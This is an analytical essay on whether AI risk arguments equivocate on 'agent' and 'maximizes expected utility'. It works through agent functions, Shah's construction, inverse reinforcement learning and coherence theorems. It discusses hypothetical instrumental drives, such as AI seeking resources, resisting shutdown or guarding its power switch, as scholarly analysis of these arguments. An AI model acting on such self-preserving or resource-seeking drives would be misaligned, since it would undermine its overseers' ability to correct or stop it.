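# "Agent" and "goal-directed" in arguments about AI risk: what the agent function does and does not show

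## What "agent" means in AI textbooks and in risk arguments

In artificial intelligence (AI) textbooks, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. This definition is broad enough to include any computer program. Writers who argue that advanced AI could be dangerous use the word much more narrowly, for a system that pursues certain outcomes and changes its actions as needed to reach them. Such a system might gather resources or resist shutdown, because doing so helps with almost any goal. A pocket calculator is an agent in the textbook sense but doesn't raise this concern. An argument that moves from "advanced AI systems will be agents" to a warning about what they will pursue therefore needs a further step showing that they will be agents in the narrower sense.

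### The textbook definition

In the "Intelligent Agents" chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon it through effectors. The same chapter in the third edition keeps this definition but replaces "effectors" with "actuators". A robot has cameras for sensors and motors for actuators. A program receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and it acts by displaying text, writing files and sending packets.

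A percept is what the agent perceives at one instant. The agent's percept sequence is everything it has perceived so far, and its next action may depend on any part of that sequence but on nothing else. A list that pairs every possible percept sequence with an action therefore fully describes the agent's behaviour. This mapping is the agent function. Gini (2019), in *Introduction to Intelligent Agents*, writes it as $f: P^* \rightarrow A$, where $P^*$ is the set of percept sequences and $A$ the set of actions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards, call the same mapping a policy.

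Russell and Norvig's standing example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is on and whether there is dirt there. It can move left, move right, suck, or do nothing. One simple agent function has it suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. The table for that function begins like this:

| Percept sequence | Action |
|---|---|
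| [A, Clean] | Right |
| [A, Dirty] | Suck |
| [B, Clean] | Left |
| [B, Dirty] | Suck |
| [A, Clean], [A, Clean] | Right |
| [A, Clean], [A, Dirty] | Suck |
| … | … |

The table is infinite unless the sequences have a maximum length. With four possible percepts, there are 4 sequences of length one, 16 of length two, and about 1.4 million of length ten or less.

An agent program is the code, running on a physical device, that implements an agent function. For the vacuum cleaner, three lines are enough: if the square is dirty, suck; if it is clean and the location is A, go right; if it is clean and the location is B, go left. A second program could store the agent function as a table and look up each action, which is feasible for a short run in this world but infeasible almost anywhere else (Russell and Norvig put the table for chess at about $35^{100}$ entries). A third could predict the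 state of both squares after each available action and pick the action with the best predicted result. If it broke ties in favour of moving, it would behave the same way as the other two.

So very different programs can implement the same agent function. An observer could in principle compile the function by trying every input and recording the output, but the finished table would not show whether the device plans, looks things up or follows three rules.

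Russell and Norvig wrote that the notion of an agent is a tool for analysing systems, "not an absolute characterization that divides the world into agents and non-agents". In 1995 they illustrated the point with a clock, a "degenerate" agent whose percept sequence is empty. The third edition uses a hand-held calculator, which one could view as an agent that chooses to display "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =", though this would hardly help anyone to understand calculators. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* goes further and lists the wind, gravity and a lamp as examples in a section headed *Agents*.

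Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that every program is an agent if its environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output, taking input counts as sensing, and producing output counts as acting. They therefore added conditions. Their "autonomous agent" is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, does so "in pursuit of its own agenda", and by acting affects what it will sense later. A payroll program fails on two counts, since its output does not normally alter its later input and it runs once and then lies idle until someone calls it again. A spell checker that corrects text as the user types might pass, and a thermostat and a bacterium do pass. Franklin and Graesser accepted such results as normal at the edges of a definition. But a reader who saw only the phrase "its own agenda" would probably not guess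 that it covers thermostats, whose agenda is built in by a designer.

Russell and Norvig's book also uses "agent" in a more demanding sense. Its opening chapter says that all computer programs do something, then lists what people expect of computer agents beyond that: to operate autonomously, perceive their environment, persist over a long period, adapt to change, and "create and pursue goals". A calculator doesn't meet this standard because it does not create goals. Anyone who cites the book to claim that a system is an agent could mean either sense.

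### Performance measures and rationality

The definition of an agent function doesn't require the agent to do anything well. A table that has the vacuum cleaner suck on clean squares and sit still on dirty ones is still an agent function. To compare agent functions, Russell and Norvig use a performance measure, a rule that scores the sequence of states the environment goes through as the agent acts. The designer usually chooses this measure. It excludes the agent's own opinion of its performance, because an agent that graded itself could get a perfect score by deluding itself. A rational agent is one that, for every possible percept sequence, takes the action with the highest expected score, given what it has perceived and its built-in knowledge.

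Choosing the performance measure is harder than it looks. If a cleaning robot is scored by the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift, the rational course is to clean the floor, dump the dirt and clean it up again. Awarding one point for each clean square at each time step avoids this. But the formal framework does not require the measure to be sensible. One of the measures Russell and Norvig listed in 1995 gives the highest marks to a vacuum agent that also goes windsurfing at the weekend.

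Whether the three-line program is rational depends on the performance measure. Suppose it runs for 1,000 time steps and scores one point per clean square per step. Its sensors are accurate, it moves between two squares whose layout is known in advance, and clean squares stay clean. No other agent has a higher expected score under these conditions, so the program is rational. If the measure also subtracts a point for every move, the program is irrational, even though its agent function hasn't changed. Once both squares are clean, it keeps moving between them and earns one point per step, while an agent that stayed still would earn two.

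Rationality in this sense is a relation between a system and a measure that someone applies to it. A system can have an agent function without being rational, and it can be rational by an outside measure without having a goal of its own. The three lines of code contain no description of a clean floor. Russell and Norvig say in a footnote to the 1995 chapter that the goals in their list of example agents need not exist inside the agent and simply describe how someone will judge the design.

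Poole and Mackworth use a separate term, "purposive agents", for agents that prefer some states of the world to others and act to bring about the ones they prefer (*Agents Situated in Environments*, in the third edition of their book). Treating an agent as purposive is a modelling assumption that may or may not suit the application. A thermostat has preferences embedded in it, such as for a room at a pleasant temperature, though it arguably does not know that it has them. They add that an agent's preferences are often those of its designer, although some agents acquire goals while running.

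### Utility and expected utility

Goals sort states of the world into two bins, achieved and not achieved. A taxi has many ways to reach its destination, and some are quicker, cheaper or safer than others, so a program that has to choose well among them needs a finer scale. A utility function provides it by assigning each possible outcome a number, higher for what is preferable. Where the results of an action are uncertain, the usual rule is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and take the action with the largest total:

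$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ runs over its possible outcomes, and $EU$ stands for expected utility. Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and 60 minutes otherwise, while the back road always takes 30. If utility is minus the number of minutes, the motorway has an expected utility of −24 and the back road −30, so the taxi should take the motorway. If a 60-minute trip makes the passenger miss a flight and so has a utility of −200, the motorway's expected utility drops to −38 and the taxi should take the back road. Lowering the utility of the 60-minute trip from −60 to −200 changes the best action, even though the probabilities and the order of the outcomes from best to worst stay the same.

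In Russell and Norvig's account, a utility function is essentially the performance measure moved inside the agent. An agent that has one can weigh conflicting goals, such as speed and safety, and can balance the chance of reaching a goal against its importance. They add that this is one way to be rational among others. They write that the three-line vacuum program, which is rational by the clean-squares measure, "has no idea what its utility function is". A little later they make a statement that is quoted more often, that any rational agent must behave *as if* it had a utility function whose expected value it tries to maximize. The two remarks are consistent because the one about the vacuum program concerns what the program contains, while the later one concerns only how an agent behaves. Without the "as if", the later remark would also be about what the program contains, and the vacuum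 program would be a counterexample.

### Three readings of "agent"

On the **input-output reading**, calling a system an agent means that it has an agent function. The calculator, the payroll program and the vacuum cleaner all qualify, and so does every AI system that anyone has built or will build.

The **utility-representation reading** appears to require more, namely that the system's behaviour maximizes some utility function. The function need not appear in the code. The vacuum program meets this condition, since its behaviour maximizes expected points for clean squares. How much the condition excludes depends on what the utility function may score. It could score outcomes, meaning states of the world described without reference to the actions that led to them, or whole histories, meaning full sequences of observations and actions. If it may score histories, the condition excludes nothing,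 because any behaviour maximizes some utility function of this kind.

On the **goal-pursuit reading**, an agent, or goal-directed system, steers towards certain outcomes and changes its actions when circumstances change. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) gives a similar working definition, in which an agent is an entity within a larger system that exhibits perception, action and goal-directedness. Precise accounts of goal-directedness disagree about borderline cases such as thermostats, but Russell and Norvig's comparison of two taxis illustrates the difference these accounts are trying to capture. One taxi has a rule to brake when it detects brake lights ahead. The other has the goal of not hitting other cars, predicts that the car in front will slow down, and works out that only braking will achieve the goal. On a dry road, an observer might not be able to tell them apart.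 When it starts to rain, the second taxi revises its estimate of how well its brakes work, and all the behaviour that depends on that estimate changes at once, whereas somebody has to rewrite many of the first taxi's rules.

Behaviour that serves an end is therefore weak evidence of goal pursuit until we see what happens when something disturbs it. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If the ball is taken from its grasp, the beetle carries on and makes the motions of plugging the nest without it. Similarly, the vacuum program without its location sensor perceives only "dirty" or "clean". If its rule is to move left whenever the square is clean, that move will fail forever when the machine starts on the left-hand square.

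Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, would reserve the word for systems near the goal-pursuit end. Bent traces its use in AI to a 1973 paper on the "actor model" of computation and finds that by the 1990s researchers were already complaining that nobody agreed on a definition. Recent work on large language models, which are trained to predict and produce text, has added to the confusion. For example, two papers at the same AI conference used "agent" for a hierarchy of language models that makes medical decisions and for learning systems that play hide and seek in a simulated environment. Bent proposes that an agent must, at minimum, have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue objectives by planning over several steps, and keep a representation of the environment's state from one interaction to the next. Simple input-output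 mappings don't meet these requirements, and neither would the three-line vacuum program, since it has no memory and doesn't plan.

Bent bases these requirements on Russell and Norvig's list of expectations for agents, which ends with creating and pursuing goals. Franklin and Graesser had concluded that the same book's sensors-and-actuators definition covers every program. Both definitions are taken accurately from Russell and Norvig, so a citation to the textbook can easily mislead.

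"AI agent" has also become a product label, mostly for software in which a language model works through a task in a loop and uses tools such as a web browser. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, quote Google's description of such products as software that pursues goals on behalf of users. They object that sellers can describe products this way and then, when challenged, fall back on the minimal technical sense of "agent".

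### Where the meaning can shift

A short argument for expecting trouble from advanced AI goes like this:

1. An advanced AI system is an agent.
2. Agents maximize expected utility.
3. Anything that maximizes expected utility seeks resources and tries to preserve itself.
4. Therefore an advanced AI system will seek resources and try to preserve itself.

The tendencies in premise 3 are examples of instrumental drives, which are tendencies to seek something because it helps with many different final goals. Published arguments are more detailed than these four lines, but the short version is still worth testing because its form is valid, so the conclusion follows from the premises if every word keeps its meaning from line to line.

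Equivocation is the fallacy in which a word changes meaning within an argument. For example, someone might argue that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark. The first premise is true only if "light" refers to weight, and the second only if it refers to colour. This could happen in two places in the argument about AI. "Agent" could change meaning between premises 1 and 2, and "maximizes expected utility" between premises 2 and 3.

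Premise 1 is certainly true on the input-output reading, because it holds for every program. But premise 2 is then false if it means that agents work out which action has the highest expected utility, because the calculator and the three-line vacuum program don't do this. On the utility-representation reading, "maximizes expected utility" means only that some utility function fits the behaviour. If there is no limit on what that function may score, premise 2 is also certainly true, but the calculator then counts as maximizing expected utility. Premise 3 would then imply that the calculator seeks resources, which it does not.

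Premise 3 is more plausible on the goal-pursuit reading. A system that steers towards an outcome and looks for another route when something blocks the first has a use for resources and for staying in operation, though how much depends on the outcome and on what else the system could do. Premise 2 becomes a substantive claim about consistency, since a system could pursue goals so inconsistently that no single utility function over outcomes describes what it does. Premise 1 becomes a prediction about what developers will build and what their training methods will produce, and the fact that every program has an agent function does not support it.

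It is easy to slide from one meaning of "agent" to another. *Agent*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, starts with an entity that has a utility function and takes the action that maximizes it, and adds that such entities are also called "goal-seeking". It then introduces Russell and Norvig's sensors-and-actuators definition with the words "more generally", and a paragraph later it turns to danger. The entry does not commit the fallacy, because its warning covers only minds that "actively engage in goal-directed behavior", but a hurried reader could easily think the warning applies to everything with sensors and actuators. In a 2020 note, its editors acknowledged that the page overlaps with two others and may not be consistent with them.

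## How any program can be described as maximizing utility

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) gives a short proof that any behaviour maximizes some utility function over histories. Shah, an AI safety researcher, was replying to people who argued from theorems about rational choice that any sufficiently intelligent AI system will have goals. He answered that the theorems show only that such a system maximizes some utility function, which is true of every system.

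### Shah's construction

Take any policy at all. Write $h$ for the history up to some moment and $a$ for an action, and define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The utility of a run is the sum of these numbers over its steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, no policy can total more than 1,000. The original policy totals exactly 1,000 however the environment responds, because each action it takes scores 1. Its expected utility is therefore also 1,000, and no other policy has a higher expected utility.

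The proof needs a small fix if actions can change the length of the run. Suppose a robot's policy takes it off a ledge at step 10, which ends the run with a total of 10. A rival policy that keeps the robot on the ledge loses one point at step 10 but can collect another 990 afterwards. Giving 0 for every step after the first departure from the original policy fixes this, because the rival then totals 9 and the original policy's 10 is again the highest score.

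Shah noted that the construction was not new and linked to a proof by Leike, Krueger and colleagues in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They proposed to use a user's feedback to train a model of what the user wants, and then to use that model to reward another system for good behaviour. To show that a suitable reward could exist, they let $H$ be the set of histories in which the system behaves as intended and avoids failures such as preventing people from switching it off. If $H$ isn't empty, it is enough to reward the system every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to $H$. Shah's function, with the repair, is the case where $H$ contains only the histories that follow one given policy.

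Leike and colleagues used the proof to justify an ambitious goal, but they listed questions it leaves open, including whether a model could represent a suitable reward function and learn it from a realistic amount of data. Shah used the proof to argue that the existence of such a function shows little, because one exists for every behaviour, including behaviour that nobody wants.

### Eighty-one vacuum cleaners

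Russell and Norvig's vacuum world is small enough to check this by hand. If we leave aside the option of doing nothing, a memoryless table, in which the action depends only on the current percept, has four rows with three choices each, so there are $3^4 = 81$ such tables. Two of them are:

| Percept | Cleaner | Dirt-avoider |
|---|---|---|
| [A, Clean] | Right | Left |
| [A, Dirty] | Suck | Right |
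| [B, Clean] | Left | Right |
| [B, Dirty] | Suck | Left |

The cleaner is the three-line program from the previous section. The dirt-avoider leaves any dirty square at once, and on a clean square it pushes against the outer wall and stays there. If both squares are dirty, it moves back and forth between them forever.

If both machines start on square A with both squares dirty, and each earns one point per clean square after every action, then over 1,000 steps the cleaner earns 1,998 points and the dirt-avoider earns none. But each machine scores 1,000 out of 1,000 on its own $U$. Each scores 0 on the other's $U$ because the two tables differ in every row. Each of the other 79 tables also scores 1,000 on its own $U$.

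A table with memory, whose action can depend on the whole percept sequence, also maximizes some utility function perfectly. This is true of all $3^{20}$ tables, or about 3.5 billion, that are possible for a run of two steps.

### The twitching robot

Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent whose policy consists of randomly generated actions. He doesn't count any of these as goal-directed, though each maximizes its own $U$.

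The robot in the first example twitches without trying to keep twitching. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, points out that it maximizes neither the probability nor the duration of its twitching. The robot could be a random number generator connected to a motor. If a bearing seizes, the twitching stops, and the robot will have done nothing to prevent it. A utility function that gives 1 to whatever actually happened and 0 to everything else is still at its maximum, since what happened includes the breakdown. A robot that aimed to twitch as much as possible would have reason to oil the bearing, collect spare parts and keep people away from its power switch. Shah agrees that a robot like that would be dangerous.

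Even a utility function that gives credit for twitching need not produce the dangerous robot. Suppose a twitch at step $t$ is worth $3^{-t}$. All later twitches together are then worth at most half as much as the present one:

$$\sum_{s>t} 3^{-s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3^{-t}$$

A system that maximized this total would never skip a twitch now to protect its power supply. If every twitch counted equally, skipping a few to secure many more would increase the total. If the motor had already jammed, even a maximizer that favored earlier twitches would have a use for a repair kit, whereas the random number generator would keep sending signals to the jammed motor.

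Someone might object that a twitching robot isn't intelligent, and the worry is only about intelligent systems. Shah replied that a system could contain an accurate model of the world, and of how to change it, without its actions depending on that model. He agreed that nobody would build such a system, but that is an empirical fact about AI developers and doesn't follow from the system's intelligence alone.

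### Why the description predicts nothing

Anyone who knew the taxi's utility function and the travel times could work out in advance which road it should take. Shah's $U$ can't be used this way, because filling in its value for the next step requires already knowing what the policy will do then. If the dirt-avoider unexpectedly sucks at step 501, our table was wrong, and the corrected $U$ gives it a point for sucking, so its total is still 1,000.

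*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, puts this in terms of coherence, which means having preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other. So no observation can refute the claim that a system maximizes some utility function, and the claim alone doesn't help predict what the system will do.

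The same problem can weaken warnings about utility maximizers, such as the common warning that a very powerful system whose utility function is even slightly wrong would cause a catastrophe. Shah considers utility functions that assign 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest. If such a function mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe, it is slightly wrong, but the result is a sore toe rather than a catastrophe. The warning makes more sense for a function that gets a broad concept wrong, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Such functions are a small, special subset of all utility functions, and a proof that some utility function exists does not show that it belongs to this subset.

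### Inferring goals from behaviour

Researchers who try to infer what someone wants from what they do have run into the same problem. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to recover a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal. This is the reverse of reinforcement learning, which goes from rewards to a policy.

Ng and Russell began by characterizing all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition for rewards that depend only on the state of the world. Relabel the actions so that the policy's choice in every state is $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$, and let $V$ list the total reward that the policy can expect from each state, with later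 rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

$$P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V \quad\text{in every state, where}\quad V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R.$$

In words, no other action leads on average to a better next state. These conditions are linear inequalities in the rewards $R$, so if two reward functions satisfy them, their sum and any positive multiple of either do too. Mario Martin, in lecture slides on the method, calls the problem ill-posed because any $R$ that meets the constraints is valid, including $R=0$, which makes every policy optimal.

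In the vacuum world, the cleaner is optimal if each clean square earns a point, and also if points come only when both squares are clean. Someone who knew its entire table could not tell which of the two reward functions it was pursuing, but an optimal machine's choice in a new situation could show which. Suppose one button is certain to clean exactly one square, and another cleans both squares with probability 0.4 and otherwise does nothing. If each clean square counts, the first button is worth 1 point per step on average and the second 0.8, so an optimal machine would press the first. If only a completely clean floor counts, the first is worth 0 and the second 0.4, so it would press the second.

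Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, say that this sort of ambiguity goes away when one can observe optimal policies across a wide enough class of environments. The rewards are then determined except for an added constant and a positive multiplier, neither of which changes which behaviour is best. But people don't behave optimally, and an observer who has to infer their mistakes along with their rewards faces a worse ambiguity.

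They split behaviour into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill and bias. A pair $(p,R)$ fits a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function there is a planner that makes the pair fit. The proof takes a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$. Three pairs that fit any policy are:

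- a planner that always outputs $\pi$, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else;
- an "anti-greedy" planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

The reward function in the greedy pair is Shah's $U$, with states in place of histories.

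Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and its reward. Given any pair that fits, a short program can apply the planner to the reward to get the policy and then build one of the three degenerate pairs from it. In any reasonable programming language, the degenerate pairs are therefore about as short as the shortest pair that fits. They conjecture that a description that matched human judgement would probably be longer, because it would have to include the size of each bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even without that conjecture, simplicity cannot distinguish a person's reward function from its exact opposite, because reversing the sign of both the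 planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length.

More observation would not help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People evidently share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

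### Restrictions that give the claim content

One way to make "maximizes utility" informative is to let the utility function score only outcomes. This rules out Shah's $U$, which scores the actions themselves. AI Impacts illustrates the difference with a passenger who buys a round trip and ends up back at home with less money. The airline could claim to have "money pumped" the passenger, meaning that it led them through a series of trades and back to the start, but poorer. The trip is a loss if only the passenger's final location and money count. But passengers also care about the journey, which is part of the history, so this kind of money pumping doesn't worry them.

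In the vacuum world, suppose utility depends only on how many squares are clean at each step, and that clean squares stay clean. A table counts as maximizing utility if no policy does better from any starting position. If more clean squares are better, only the cleaner qualifies among the 81 tables. If fewer are better, the 36 tables that never suck on a dirty square qualify, including the dirt-avoider. The other 44 maximize neither utility. However, all 81 qualify if the utility function gives every floor the same score, as with $R=0$ in Ng and Russell, so the restriction also has to exclude complete indifference.

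Whether a table counts as a maximizer also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. One of the 44 tables sucks up dirt in A, ignores dirt in B and always returns to A. It counts as a maximizer once we allow a utility function that scores only A's floor. At the extreme, the machine might write each action to a log file. A complete snapshot of the world would then include the log, so a utility function over snapshots could score the whole history. Shah adds that utility functions over snapshots can't capture everything people care about, and that we have no reason to simply assume that an AI system will have one.

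John Broome discussed the general problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences form a circle, which violates transitivity, one of the usual axioms of rational preference. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different option from staying at home after turning down Rome, which makes four options and removes the circle. But anyone with circular preferences can make the same reply, and if every such distinction counts, transitivity rules out nothing.

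Broome's remedy was to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The cowardice in Maurice's case might qualify, but whether a robot's arm jerked left or right at step 212 presumably would not. Someone therefore has to judge what it is rational to care about before applying the axioms, because that judgement doesn't follow from the axioms themselves. The rule is also hard to use for predicting what machines will do, because it is a standard for assessing preferences, and a machine could easily have preferences that don't meet it.

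Another restriction is to require a utility function that is simple to state. "One point per clean square" takes one line. A random table for the vacuum cleaner covering percept sequences of up to ten steps has about 1.4 million rows, and almost every such table takes about 2.2 million bits to write down. Its $U$ is no shorter, because anyone who has $U$ can recover the table from it. Requiring simplicity therefore excludes nearly all random policies. It still allows the twitching robot if the robot makes the same movement at every step, since "one point per twitch" is as short as the rule about clean squares. Shah expects that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple. That seems reasonable as a guess about which functions people would write down, but a simple utility function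 doesn't guarantee that a system is goal-directed. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also suggests that requiring simplicity does little if the planner can vary as well.

The most useful restriction may be to fix one utility function in advance and see whether it still predicts the behaviour in new situations. The observer also has to fix how competent the system is assumed to be, or any failed prediction could be blamed on poor planning. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* makes a related suggestion. It accepts that maximizing some utility function does not imply goal-directed behaviour, but argues that if modelling a system as a maximizer is a good idea for an observer, the system's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to that observer.

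Suppose we have watched the three-line vacuum program and hypothesize that it maximizes a utility of "one point per clean square". In the ordinary two-square world, this hypothesis predicts every move until the floor is clean. Then someone swaps the motor wires, so that the command "right" moves the machine left. The machine starts on a clean square A, with dirt in B. Its first attempt to go right fails, which is no evidence against the hypothesis, because the program had no information about the swap. A competent maximizer of clean squares would soon try something else. The three-line program issues the same command a thousand times and never leaves A, so the hypothesis is false for that program. A program that tried "left" after a few failures, reached B and cleaned it would have passed the test. Both programs would still score 1,000 out of 1,000, each on its own $U$.

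## What coherence theorems assume and prove

Many people who write about AI risk cite mathematical results they call coherence theorems as a reason to expect advanced systems to maximize expected utility in more than the trivial sense. Roughly, they take these results to show that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes needlessly give up things it wants, and a highly capable system presumably wouldn't do that. But whether an agent has needlessly given something up depends on what it wants, which the theorems don't specify.

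### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem about expected utility. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. They assumed four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
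- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other probability above zero.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

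An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that, for all lotteries X and Y,

$$X \text{ is at least as good as } Y \iff \sum_o P_X(o)\,u(o) \ge \sum_o P_Y(o)\,u(o).$$

To see where the numbers come from, suppose an agent likes apples best, then bananas, then cherries. Give the apple a utility of 1 and the cherry a utility of 0. The axioms guarantee that there is exactly one probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between a certain banana and a gamble that gives an apple with probability $p$ and a cherry otherwise. The banana's utility is $p$. If $p$ is 0.7, an even chance of an apple or a banana has an expected utility of 0.85, so the agent must prefer it to an 80% chance of an apple and otherwise a cherry, which has an expected utility of 0.8. The three utilities determine the agent's preference between any two of the infinitely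 many lotteries over these fruits.

Shah therefore describes the theorem as a way to write down an agent's choices compactly. The 0.7 came from the agent's own preferences, and another agent could have 0.1, or could like cherries best. The outcomes could also be whole histories instead of fruit, in which case Shah's construction from the previous section gives a suitable $u$ for any policy. Waste and exploitation don't appear in the theorem, so predicting what a capable system will do requires a separate argument that breaking an axiom leaves the system worse off.

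### Paying to go in circles

The usual argument for transitivity is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple:

| Trade | Fruit it now holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Apple | 0 cents |
| Apple for cherry | Cherry | 1 cent |
| Cherry for banana | Banana | 2 cents |
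| Banana for apple | Apple | 3 cents |

The agent is back where it started and three cents poorer. If the trader keeps going, ten thousand rounds will cost it 300 dollars.

An agent that saw all three trades coming might refuse the first. Philosophers have therefore looked for pumps that work on agents who use backward induction, working out what they would choose at the last step, then at the step before it, and so on. One objection is that this reasoning requires an agent to trust its own future rationality even at points it could reach only by acting irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out that this objection doesn't apply when, at every step, backward induction recommends a move that ends the game.

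Here is a pump with that property. The agent first chooses between buying an apple for one cent and moving on. If it moves on, it can take a free banana, or move on again and choose between a free cherry and a free apple. At the last step it would take the cherry, so at the second step it is choosing between a banana and a cherry, and it would take the banana. At the first step it is therefore choosing between a one-cent apple and a banana, and it buys the apple, although it could have had one free by moving on twice.

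Both pumps assume that the agent cares only about which fruit and how much money it ends up with. But an agent could instead have preferences over whole sequences of trades. If its favourite is the sequence in the table, payments included, then it got what it wanted, like the round-trip passenger in the previous section, and refusing the first trade would have been a mistake. An observer who saw only the trades couldn't tell which kind of preferences the agent had.

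Preferences like these are strange, and a training process that scored a system on its final stock of fruit and money would presumably remove them. That may be a good reason to expect a system to care about outcomes, but it is a claim about how developers train systems, which the money pump argument assumes.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the argument for a general audience in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He starts from behaviour that is wasteful by the agent's own standards and tries to show that avoiding it leads to maximising expected utility.

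In one of his examples, a hospital administrator named Robert has a budget of 100 million dollars and cares only about how many lives it saves. A dialysis machine costs 100,000 dollars and saves three lives. A liver transplant costs a million dollars and saves one. If the hospital could use ten more dialysis machines and Robert pays for the transplant instead, he saves one life with money that could have saved thirty. Unless his choices fit a consistent price per life, he could generally save more lives by spending the same budget differently. There are exceptions when a single option is too large for what is left of the budget. Robert doesn't need to have a price in mind. If he accepts everything below 500,000 dollars per life and refuses everything above 600,000, any price in between fits his behaviour.

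A similar argument works for someone with several goals. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. This leaves her with five apples and one orange, so she would have done better not to trade. This is true however much she values an orange, provided she wants more apples. Decision theorists call a strategy like hers dominated, because another available strategy does better in some respect she cares about and worse in none.

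Yudkowsky introduces uncertainty with a version of the Allais paradox, a result about how people choose between gambles. Most people prefer a certain million dollars to a 90% chance of five million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of five million to a 50% chance of one million. If $u_1$ and $u_5$ are the utilities of one and five million, and getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires $u_1 > 0.9\,u_5$. The second requires $0.45\,u_5 > 0.5\,u_1$, or $0.9\,u_5 > u_1$, so no utility function satisfies both.

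These preferences can also cost money. Imagine a switch set to A, and a coin toss that you get nothing for losing. If you win, you get a certain million if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of five million if it is at B. Before the toss, A gives you a 50% chance of a million and B a 45% chance of five million. You prefer B, so you pay a cent to move the switch. If you win the toss, you now prefer the certain million, so you pay another cent to move it back. Leaving the switch at A would have saved you one cent if you lost the toss and two if you won.

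Yudkowsky admits that no real system can make its choices perfectly consistent, because the calculations would take too long. But if a machine is far more capable than we are, we probably won't be able to spot whatever waste remains, so it will look to us as if it has consistent probabilities and utilities, whatever is going on inside. This version of the argument doesn't require that the machine contain a utility function or that anyone run a money pump on it. The money lost in the pump can stand for time or anything else the machine could have used.

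The argument assumes that the machine already wants something, and Yudkowsky is fairly open about this. In his examples, Robert wants to save lives, Alice wants fruit, and the gambler wants money. Yudkowsky thinks that valuing the feeling of certainty during the minute before the toss would be a poor reason for a gambler to give up a chance at five million dollars, but he doesn't call it a mathematical error. He writes in a footnote that his examples are only "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". As far as he understands it, the real argument for expected utility is the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald.

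Shah argues that if these theorems give reason to worry about AI, they should also do so in a deterministic world whose future the AI can predict perfectly. In such a world the AI has no use for probabilities, and independence and continuity impose almost no constraints. The theorems then require only that the AI rank outcomes consistently, so that if it chooses A over B and B over C, it also chooses A over C. Nobody could infer from this alone that the AI is dangerous, because an AI that ranks its own shutdown first is as consistent as one that ranks it last.

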